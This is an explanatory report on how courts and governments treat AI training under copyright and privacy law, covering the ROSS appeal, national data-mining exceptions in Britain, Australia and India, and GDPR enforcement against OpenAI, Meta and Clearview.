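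Judge Bibas called the issues "hard" when he explained why the appeals court should hear them before a trial, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. On appeal, ROSS and its supporters argued that AI was too important for the ruling to stand. ROSS said in its brief that its copying had "radically promoted scientific progress", as Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reported. One of the ten supporting briefs included the argument that existing precedents do not fit AI neatly. At the hearing in June 2026, ROSS's lawyer said that Bibas's ruling put "the core technology of the AI revolution" in question, according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026).

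The three appeals judges ruled unanimously for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's framing suggested a case about the future of legal AI, but "this is no more than an ordinary copyright case". The editors had made enough creative choices for copyright to protect the headnotes. ROSS had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose. It had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

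ROSS argued that training was a different use from publishing. The court considered training only an intermediate step toward a competing research service and called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). ROSS also relied on an April 2026 decision in which the same court found that a website's republishing of building codes was probably fair use. But in that case the codes' owner had failed to prove that it lost business (Sterne Kessler, *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*).

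Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling, mainly over the merger doctrine, which denies protection to a sentence when its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The criticism is reasonable for headnotes, since Westlaw told its editors to generally follow the court's own language. If ROSS had won on this point, the court would not have needed to consider fair use.

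The ruling has clear limits for generative AI. ROSS's system generated no new text, and ROSS built it for one market, where Thomson Reuters already sold the same service. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own search tool on the headnotes. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about cooking and physics as well as law, so a judge could find that its purpose differs from that of almost any single work in its training set.

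Part of the reasoning in the ROSS case could still hurt chatbot developers. OpenAI told the White House that its models extract patterns instead of replicating works. ROSS's search engine also learned patterns and never displayed a headnote, but ROSS lost because the judges considered what the product was for, not just the training step. A newspaper suing over a chatbot that answers questions about the news could use the same reasoning.

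### The White House took a side

The Copyright Office, whose views do not bind courts, published its own analysis on May 9, 2025, as a "pre-publication" version of a longer report. It found that training would often be transformative and that some uses, such as noncommercial research, were likely to be fair. But it said that commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content, especially after illegal access, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". The Office accepted the dilution theory before Chhabria did, and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention.

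The next day the Trump administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman, linked the dismissal to her refusal to approve the use of copyrighted works for AI training. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, since the administration had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days earlier. Perlmutter sued, and in September 2025 an appeals court let her return to work while the case continued.

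President Trump accepted the necessity argument in public that July. He said at an AI event that running a successful AI program while paying for every article and book was "not doable", and that China was not doing it. He compared training to a person reading a book. But the AI Action Plan his administration released that day contained no proposal on copyright.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on AI. The administration said it believed that training on copyrighted material is lawful, acknowledged that others disagree, and recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts. The only new exemption it asked Congress to consider on this subject would let copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability.

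Later that year, the Justice Department took OpenAI's side in court. It told a New York judge that using copyrighted texts for training should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Lehane had requested this sort of help in 2025, when he asked the government to intervene in lawsuits. His request may not have been the cause, since many companies and investors wanted the same thing.

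### The case against OpenAI in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers have since brought related claims. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. If each work counted separately, even the usual minimum damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by early November 2026.

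On October 30 OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use for training, including briefs from the Justice Department, libraries, Sag and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not mention any of the briefs on the other side. It also left out a brief that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had asked to file the day before. The Foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If a judge adopted this position, OpenAI would win its argument about training but still owe publishers money.

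The Copyright Alliance supports the publishers. It relies on the Warhol decision and the Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS, and it lists licensing deals as evidence that a market for training data exists, including OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer. The deals are good evidence against the claim that licensing is impracticable, at least with large publishers. They are weaker evidence that the law requires a license, because a company might pay for convenient access, for up-to-date articles or to avoid a lawsuit.

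Whoever loses can appeal to the Second Circuit, the court that decided the Google Books case. The Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, so the law on generative AI still rests on trial judges' decisions, which do not bind other courts. ROSS normally has until late December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear its case. The dispute over the remaining headnotes can continue in the trial court even if ROSS does not ask.

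### Would the same arguments excuse a person?

David Atkinson, who co-wrote *Unsettled Law*, argues in *Unfair Learning* (2025) that every argument for AI fair use applies at least equally to humans. A student who downloaded a hundred thousand pirated books to educate herself could say that she only wants the ideas, that she will write new things, that society will benefit from her education, and that she can't possibly negotiate with every author. No court would accept this. Atkinson concludes that if judges accept these arguments from AI companies, they either give machines a privilege that they deny to people or make it unnecessary for anyone to pay for books. The Copyright Office similarly said that a student could not rely on fair use to copy all the books in a library.

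Sag's theory offers the best reply to Atkinson, who is wrong that every argument carries over. The student reads the books, so she gets for free what their authors sell. Training a model on a novel doesn't replace anyone's reading of it. The rule doesn't favor machines, because a linguist who copies ten thousand novels to count the adverbs has the same defense.

But he is right about many of them. The student could make the arguments about social value and the difficulty of licensing as well as OpenAI can, and she could add that students in rival countries read pirated books. These arguments persuade people when they are made for AI only because people think AI matters more than a student does. The phrase "freedom to learn" has the same problem, because Americans are free to learn from books but have to buy or borrow them first.

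Alsup's ruling mostly avoids the double standard. Anthropic could learn from the books it had bought, as a person could, and it had to pay for the ones it had pirated. The reply based on Sag's theory is also harder to apply to material that people consult for answers instead of reading for pleasure. Lawyers use headnotes to find relevant passages, and ROSS used them to train a machine to find such passages too.

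### What moved the judges

Ordinary doctrine explains the results better than AI's importance does. The outcomes follow from facts such as where the copies came from, whether the product competed with the original, and what evidence of lost sales the owners had. AI was equally important when Anthropic trained on books and when it stored pirated ones, but Alsup allowed only the training. ROSS invoked the AI revolution most directly and lost at both levels.

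AI's importance may still have influenced how Alsup saw the case. He wrote that the technology was among the most transformative that many people would see in their lifetimes. In fair use cases, courts consider whether a use transforms the purpose of a work, and a technology can change society without doing that. But his conclusion did not depend on the remark, because he had already compared the model with a reader who learns from books and then writes something different.

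In 2021 the Supreme Court gave some weight to public benefit when it held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code was fair use. But Judge Chhabria treated the value of AI mainly as a reason to think developers could pay copyright holders, and neither he nor Judge Alsup based a ruling for a developer on competition with China.

The government's support did not save ROSS. While its appeal was pending, ROSS pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. ROSS was hard for the government to help because its product was not generative and it had copied from a direct competitor. Stein's decision will be a better test of how much the government's opinion counts.

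## What did other countries decide about a copyright exception for AI training?

Japan, Singapore and the European Union passed text-and-data-mining exceptions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers who train models there can rely on those exceptions, while American developers have to rely on fair use. Britain, Australia and India had no exception for commercial training, so their governments have had to decide whether to create one under lobbying from AI companies and artists.

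### How the exceptions work

Text-and-data-mining exceptions cover only the copying needed for analysis, not publication, so a company whose chatbot reproduces long passages of a novel may still be liable. Treaties also limit which exceptions a country can adopt. Under the "three-step test", an exception must apply only to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

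| | Japan | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of adoption | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out for owners | No general right | Yes, except for scientific research | No |
| Main limit | No use for "enjoyment" of the work | Lawful access | Lawful access |

Japan's Article 30-4 permits a use if nobody is meant to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" in the work, which is close to Sag's idea of nonexpressive use. The exception is narrower than its reputation for allowing almost anything. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites official Japanese guidance that it does not cover generating material similar to protected works, copying datasets sold for analysis, or using material behind technical restrictions. Singapore is more permissive in one respect, since a developer there may use pirated copies if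 it did not know they were pirated.

The EU's 2019 directive contains two exceptions for mining copyrighted works, one of which is for scientific research. The other lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable, such as an instruction to web crawlers. Courts in Hamburg have since held that this second exception covers copying images to assemble a training dataset.

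Legislators passed these laws before any chatbot was competing with the authors whose work it had processed. In Japan and Singapore, they wanted to help companies that analyze data, including with machine learning. The laws are therefore good evidence that legislatures found the general case for data analysis persuasive, but not that they would have accepted the case for chatbots. When the EU returned to the subject in its 2024 AI Act, it left the exception unchanged and required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

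### Britain proposes an exception

British law has had an exception for noncommercial research since 2014. In 2022 the Conservative government proposed extending it to any purpose, with no opt-out, but it abandoned the plan the next year after the creative industries objected. The Labour government that took office in 2024 tried a compromise. On December 17, 2024 it opened a consultation on four options:

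- leave the law alone;
- strengthen copyright so that developers need a license in every case;
- create a broad exception with no opt-out;
- create an exception with an opt-out, and make developers disclose more about their training data.

Ministers preferred the last option, which resembled the EU's rule. They made a version of the race argument, saying that developers would train their models elsewhere if British law was stricter than that of its rivals, the United States and the EU. TechUK, a trade association, reported that some of its members considered the opt-out exception the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive.

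In January 2025 the British government publicized an estimate that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country's economy. The estimate was based on the whole economy adopting AI, not on what a copyright exception would add. British organizations can also adopt AI that was trained abroad. A British hospital, for example, can use a model trained in Texas.

On February 25, 2025, the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest, and newspapers ran a joint front-page campaign against the plan. Paul McCartney and Elton John also spoke against it.

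Opponents also fought the proposed exception in Parliament, although the government had not yet introduced a bill to create it. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments to a data bill that would have made AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of these amendments several times in the first half of 2025, but the House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, kept removing them.

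The Lords finally gave way in June. In return, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months. The Act contained neither an exception nor a duty to disclose.

### Britain backs down

The government published both documents on March 18, 2026, and said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. Only 3% of the 11,520 responses to the consultation had supported that option. About 81% favored requiring developers to get a license in every case, and 10% favored no change. These figures are weak evidence of public opinion, because many people submitted template answers written by campaign groups.

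AI developers and creators disagreed about how an opt-out would work. Several developers thought that so many copyright owners would opt out that the exception would be nearly useless. OpenAI also complained that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run. Creators predicted instead that photographers and small publishers would find opting out too difficult and lose control of their work by default. The UK government concluded that it could not tell which group was right.

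It also had little evidence that reform would increase economic growth. Officials were unsure whether reform would attract much investment, or whether that investment would benefit the country. Large AI companies had told officials that they trained their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. Energy costs and the supply of computing power also affect where companies train their models.

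The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, argued that developers would train on British works abroad regardless of British law, and that Britain would miss the economic benefits. This is a good reason to doubt that refusing an exception protects artists, but a weaker reason to create one, because companies that can already train freely elsewhere have little reason to move. An exception would probably matter most to small British firms that adapt existing models with specialist data, since they can't easily do the work overseas. This supports a much narrower exception than the one ministers had proposed.

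The copyright lawyer Oliver Fairhurst said the British government had "essentially binned all of its options" (Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). Ministers dropped the exception. They also declined to apply British copyright law to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, because they feared some companies would withdraw their models.

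Little had changed by the autumn. In August the government responded to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to make disclosure of training data compulsory, by promising to look at best practice. On October 13 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take, and asked which department was in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The old law still applies, so a developer who copies works in Britain for commercial training generally needs a license.

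### Australia refuses, then reconsiders

Australia ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception in October 2025. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the decision would give Australian creators certainty. But the government asked an advisory group to consider a system of paid collective licensing.

In July 2026, Anthropic linked a proposed $21.6 billion investment in Australia to certainty about copyright, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026), which quoted a politician who called the proposal a "dirty deal". AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was willing to pay into a fund for content if there was a simple way to make deals with owners. Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) reported that the governing Labor Party was split.

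On July 15, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist had control, including over the price, and that anything less was "theft". But two months later, journalists obtained proposals under which his government might allow such training. A letter to Albanese from copyright owners' groups, on the website of the News/Media Alliance (2026), summarizes the reports as saying that ministers were considering a safe harbor for AI developers that paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. The letter's signatories called the plans a data-mining exception "in all but name".

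The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), another alliance of copyright owners, listed three options in a letter of November 2:

1. Statutory licensing, in which the law grants permission and developers pay for it.
2. Extended collective licensing, in which an organization makes deals on behalf of owners who have not joined it as well as its members.
3. Licensing quotas.

The government had not published draft legislation by then. The coalition accused Albanese of reversing his position. The accusation is partly unfair, since collective licensing had been under discussion since 2025. But a safe harbor in return for payments to a fund would be hard to reconcile with his promise that artists would control the price.

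The fund would resemble the American scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. This gives artists some reason for concern, because Congress left that scheme's cap on awards for pain and suffering unchanged for decades.

### India proposes that developers pay

In December 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory license that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, even if the owner objected. In exchange, developers would pay royalties to a central body, which would pass the money to organizations representing different kinds of creators. The department suggested setting the royalty as a share of the revenue from the resulting AI products, so a start-up would owe nothing until it made sales.

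The department objected to each of the usual alternatives. It thought that free use would weaken the incentive to create, and that an opt-out would do little for small creators who did not know about it or could not enforce it. It also thought that individual licensing would require too many negotiations and favor the largest AI companies. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, disagreed and wanted an exception with an opt-out.

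Under India's plan, developers could train on works without permission but would have to pay for them, so the plan follows the necessity argument only in part. This is more logical than giving developers the works for free, because the difficulty of finding millions of owners is a reason not to require each one's permission, but it doesn't justify paying none of them. The money would be hard to divide, since nobody can easily measure how much one poem contributed to a model. A poet who objects to AI altogether would also have no way to refuse.

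The consultation on the proposal closed on February 6, 2026, and the Indian government had not announced a decision when the British report came out in March.

### Song lyrics, photographs and dolphins

European courts have begun to apply laws that legislators wrote without chatbots in mind. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court took this as evidence that OpenAI's models had memorized them. It held that the memorized lyrics were themselves copies, and that the data-mining exception did not cover them because storing a text is different from analyzing it. OpenAI could still appeal.

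A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly ruled for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had accused Stability of training on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that the training happened in Britain, but still argued that bringing the model into the country was like importing an infringing copy. The judge accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but there was no evidence that this one contained any of Getty's pictures. Getty took the issue to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

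The two judgments conflict less than the results suggest, because the Munich judges had evidence that particular songs were in the model, while the London judge had no such evidence for the photographs.

The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice began when a user asked Google's chatbot to summarize a Hungarian news article about the singer Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into Lake Balaton, according to Revera's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The article's publisher, Like Company, sued Google over the chatbot's answers and the alleged use of its articles for training. A Budapest court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

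Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the court's judges before they rule, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He still gave his view, some of it provisional, that the data-mining exception generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that under the exception developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

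Szpunar was less favorable to Google about chatbot answers based on articles the chatbot has just fetched from the web. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), it matters whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It also matters whether the answer only reports facts or recognizably reuses the article's wording, so that the user no longer needs to read the original. The Wikimedia Foundation took a similar position in the New York case against OpenAI.

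The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had made a competitiveness argument in its comment to the court, warning that a rash ruling could push Europe toward an economy of licensed AI services from foreign multinationals. Advocate General Szpunar did not focus on such concerns. He wrote in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that intellectual property law could address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications.

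The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel criticized the opinion for relying on 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects most to the assumption that publishers can bargain with a company like Google. If he is right, a publisher could have a right to refuse but too little bargaining power to use it. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

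### Why the competitiveness argument won in some places and lost in others

Existing law explains much of the difference. Japan, Singapore and the EU already had exceptions when the generative AI boom began, and they kept them, so developers there benefit if legislators do nothing. In Britain and Australia, where inaction benefits copyright owners, developers had to persuade the government to change the law in their favor, and neither government had changed it by early December 2026.

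Organized creators have made copyright exceptions for AI training harder to pass. The British creative industries defeated two in four years, under governments of different parties, and then joined the Australian campaign. In October 2026, all 23 members of a British coalition wrote to the Australian government to oppose an opt-out, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). But creators have been better at blocking exceptions than at getting paid. British ministers refused to make developers disclose their training data, and artists still have little recourse in Britain when companies train on their work in the United States.

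The lack of economic evidence mattered in Britain because the Act required ministers to look for it. Supporters of exceptions have tried to supply such evidence. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) argues that an exception without restrictions would bring the largest economic gains, although he also calls the EU's opt-out balanced. He warns that countries with strict laws will lose the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. That is plausible for archives that nobody has digitized yet, but less so for material already online, which foreign companies can copy.

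The $21.6 billion offer to Australia is more concrete than a forecast, but it is also a bargaining position. A company choosing a site for a data center considers electricity, land and nearby customers as well as copyright, and it can run models there that it trained elsewhere. The offer would be better evidence for an exception if Anthropic had shown how much of the investment depended on training in Australia.

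## Has AI development been given relief from privacy law?

Much of the text that developers copy for training is also personal data. American privacy law rarely restricts this copying, but European law does. Developers in Europe have so far relied on a general clause that any organization can use, and the EU is now considering a rule written specifically for AI.

### Why scraping conflicts with data protection law

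Suppose a woman writes on a public forum that her brother, whom she names, has bipolar disorder and has lost his job. A developer's software copies the page along with billions of others. This creates several problems under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

- Legal basis. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. The developer has no contract with the brother and can't ask for his consent, because it doesn't know he exists.
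- Purpose. The usual limits on purpose and quantity are hard to meet, because developers of general-purpose models collect almost everything, for uses they cannot list in advance.
- Sensitive data. The GDPR prohibits processing information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers information that people have obviously made public about themselves, but here the sister published it.
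- Correction and erasure. People can have false data corrected and can often have data deleted. The developer can delete the page from its dataset, but a trained model has no entry for the brother. Whatever it retains about him is spread across billions of numbers that also encode everything else. The developer can retrain the model without the page, which is expensive, or block certain answers, which leaves the numbers as they were.

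In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error.

### The legitimate-interest test

Since they can't get consent from everyone on the internet, developers usually rely on legitimate interest, which lets an organization process personal data without consent if it passes a balancing test. National regulators had no common position on whether this worked for AI models. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators sit together. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the test in three steps:

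1. Interest. The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, and so can detecting fraud.
2. Necessity. Using the data must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to serve it just as effectively. If the company could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, it fails here. Regulators should also look closely at how much personal data it uses.
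3. Balance. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Regulators consider how private the data is, how much of it the company takes, what could happen to people as a result, and whether they could reasonably expect this use.

The necessity step is much more demanding than the necessity argument that companies make to politicians. A developer has to explain why this particular model needs this particular personal data and why synthetic or anonymized text would not be enough, rather than just show that AI needs data in general.

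People's expectations matter a great deal in the final step. The EDPB tells regulators to ask whether the data was public, whether the person had any relationship with the company, and whether they even know the information is online. A sentence in a privacy policy does not prove that people expected their data to end up in a model. The brother's post was public, but he would have a good case on all the other points.

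A company that seems likely to fail the balancing step can add safeguards, but only those beyond what the law requires count in its favor. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with fake ones, skipping websites that object to scraping, giving people time to object between collection and training, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason.

None of this is an exemption, since a shop that films its customers faces the same test. But the EDPB left almost every result to the facts of the case, so a developer can spend heavily on a model before learning whether its training was lawful. This uncertainty is the most reasonable complaint companies make about the GDPR.

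Part of the opinion could help a developer that trained a model unlawfully. If the developer can then demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, provided that running it involves no personal data. Regulators can still penalize the training. The standard for anonymity is high, since the chance of extracting anyone's data from the model has to be insignificant.

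### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the bug, the absence of age checks, and doubts about the legal basis for the processing. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, and the Garante let ChatGPT return.

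The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante found the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, and that the Garante's approach undermined Italy's ambitions in AI.

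OpenAI won its appeal in March 2026 on jurisdiction, a ground unrelated to AI. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the regulator of that country. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the Rome court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a regulator must hand over a pending case if the company moves its base before the final decision. The Garante issued its decision nine months after the Irish recognition, when it should already have handed over the case.

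The Garante objected that the violations were already complete before the move. The judge answered that, on this argument, a court would have to examine the merits just to find out who could investigate the case. She considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, so nobody has ruled on whether the training was lawful.

A shoe retailer could have used the same rule, so this was not special treatment for AI, but it still left OpenAI without a penalty. The Cross-Border Data Forum found that by March 2026 no other European regulator had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, and wondered whether the regulators had come to fear harming innovation. They may have, but the handover to Ireland explains much of the delay, and the other regulators with open investigations transferred their files. The 2023 block, which lasted about a month, changed ChatGPT more than the fine did.

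### Meta trains on its users' posts

In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on European adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it paused in June after pressure from the Irish regulator. Meta called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation" and argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. It did not get an exemption on that argument. The pause lasted nearly a year, and the Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta used the time to improve its notices and objection process, remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

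The Irish regulator was tougher with the social network X, which was already using Europeans' posts to train the Grok chatbot. In August 2024 the regulator made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, and X agreed to stop permanently.

Meta announced that from May 27, 2025, it would train AI models on users' public posts. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training. The court refused four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that building the models was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective alternative. In balancing that interest against users' interests, the court counted in Meta's favor that the posts were already public, that Meta had taken steps to reduce identification, and that users could object or make their posts private.

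The court was more generous to Meta on sensitive data. Legitimate interest does not lift the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, such as health data. For users who had posted about their own health, the court applied the exception for information that people have made public themselves. For people whom others had written about, it held that the ban takes effect only once the person asks Meta to remove the data. The court took this idea from an EU Court of Justice ruling on search engines, which cannot check every page before indexing it.

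The comparison with search engines is weak in one respect, because a search engine can remove a link on request at any time, whereas Meta cannot easily remove a sentence from a model it has already trained. A right that people must request to use also does little for the brother in the example, who may have no Facebook account and may not know what his sister wrote. The ruling came from a summary proceeding and does not bind other courts, but it allowed the training to go ahead.

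### Clearview AI and the public-information defense

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Its software converts each face into a numerical code, or faceprint, so that police can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person. Clearview argued that the photographs were already public and that, like a search engine, it had a free-speech right to collect and analyze them.

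In the United States, this defense failed where a state law dealt directly with faceprints. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting them. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under it, and in 2021 a state judge let the case proceed. She accepted that the First Amendment gave Clearview's activity some protection, but held that the consent requirement was a permissible limit. Clearview settled in 2022, agreeing not to give most private companies in the country access to its database and to stop selling access to Illinois police for five years. In a separate class action, Clearview had so little money that the plaintiffs accepted a 23% stake in the company. A federal judge approved that settlement in 2025. Clearview still has its database and can sell to police in most of the country.

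European regulators gave the argument no weight. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR. According to noyb, which filed a criminal complaint in Austria in 2025, Clearview has largely ignored the fines.

That jurisdictional argument worked for a while in Britain. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of the law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that British data protection law did cover Clearview and sent the case back.

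Language-model developers would not necessarily lose as Clearview did. Clearview processes photographs to identify people, whereas most developers have no interest in who wrote a forum post. This difference helps them in the balancing step, but not with the claim that public information is free to take, which Clearview also made.

### Public information in American law

In a March 2025 submission to the White House that also defended fair use, Google asked for privacy laws that exempt publicly available information, so that they would not impede AI development.

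Google was mostly asking the government to keep an existing exemption. Solow-Niederman points out that even the newest state privacy laws, such as California's and Colorado's, generally do not cover publicly available information. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so Google's request mattered mainly for any law that Congress might pass.

The exemption is older than generative AI. It rests partly on the idea that people who publish something have exercised their control over it and given up any further claim to privacy. That poorly describes what happened to the brother, and it doesn't describe the sister's case very well either if she was writing for a few hundred people on a support forum.

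Solow-Niederman thinks this weakness also helps companies deal with copyright, because the blurred boundary between privacy and copyright law lets them describe the same data however suits them. OpenAI has called its training material "publicly available", which weakens objections under both laws, but when authors suing the company asked to see one of its datasets, OpenAI said it was proprietary.

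She identifies two tactics. In the first, a developer buys data from a platform. Google and OpenAI have licensed posts from Reddit, including some from forums on infertility and chronic illness. The license reduces the copyright risk, but the people who wrote the posts take no part in the deal. In the second, a company asks its own users for permission in its terms of service, which can supply both a copyright license and a privacy notice. She cites a 2025 study of six American chatbot developers, all of which trained on users' conversations by default.

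Both tactics work because privacy claims cost companies little. In two early scraping lawsuits, against OpenAI and Google, the plaintiffs dropped their privacy claims after judges dismissed their first complaints. Anthropic's copyright settlement, by contrast, cost $1.5 billion.

Meta is a good test of this account because it has similar users and products in the United States and Europe. The account fits well in the United States, where most Americans cannot use Facebook or Instagram without agreeing to let Meta train on their data, and Solow-Niederman notes that Meta gives them no way to opt out. In Europe, Meta's terms also gave it a copyright license to users' posts, but the license did not settle whether privacy law allowed the training. The regulator delayed the training for nearly a year, and users got a way to object.

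The two bodies of law stayed separate in Europe, where privacy law covers public posts and a regulator was willing to act. This suggests that the weakness of American privacy law explains more than the blurring of the boundary does. Solow-Niederman partly accepts this, since she describes that weakness as one of the conditions for the blurring. She proposes new ways to manage conflicts between the two fields, but the European comparison suggests that a privacy statute covering public data would achieve much of what her proposals aim for.

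### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Three of its changes to the GDPR would help AI developers:

- A new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or people's own interests outweigh the company's. Companies would have to limit the data they use, guard against leaks from the model, and let anyone object without giving a reason.
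- A new exception would cover sensitive data that remains in AI datasets or models. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting it and remove what they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep it but would have to prevent it from appearing in the model's output.
- A narrower definition of personal data would exclude information from the GDPR for any company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could.

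The article on legitimate interest would change the law less than its critics fear, because developers already rely on this legal basis and the balancing test would remain. The right to object would become stronger, since people would no longer have to give reasons based on their own situation. The exception for sensitive data more clearly gives AI special treatment, because an AI developer who accidentally collected thousands of medical histories could rely on it while a market researcher who did the same could not.

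### The case for the amendments, and the objections

The Commission presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports projected savings of €5 billion by 2029. According to PPC Land, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi said in September 2025 that the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive for European companies than for American ones. Some economic research has linked the GDPR to less AI patenting and a stronger position for large technology companies.

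Neither figure is specific to AI training. The €5 billion is for the whole package, which also covers cookie banners and reports of security breaches, and Draghi's figure concerns the cost of data to companies in general. The GDPR also burdens American firms. It delayed Meta because Meta wanted to use Europeans' posts. European start-ups do have one disadvantage, which is that they must follow the GDPR even when they scrape data about Americans, while an American rival with no business in Europe does not. But the amendments would also benefit the American platforms, which hold far more data about Europeans than any start-up.

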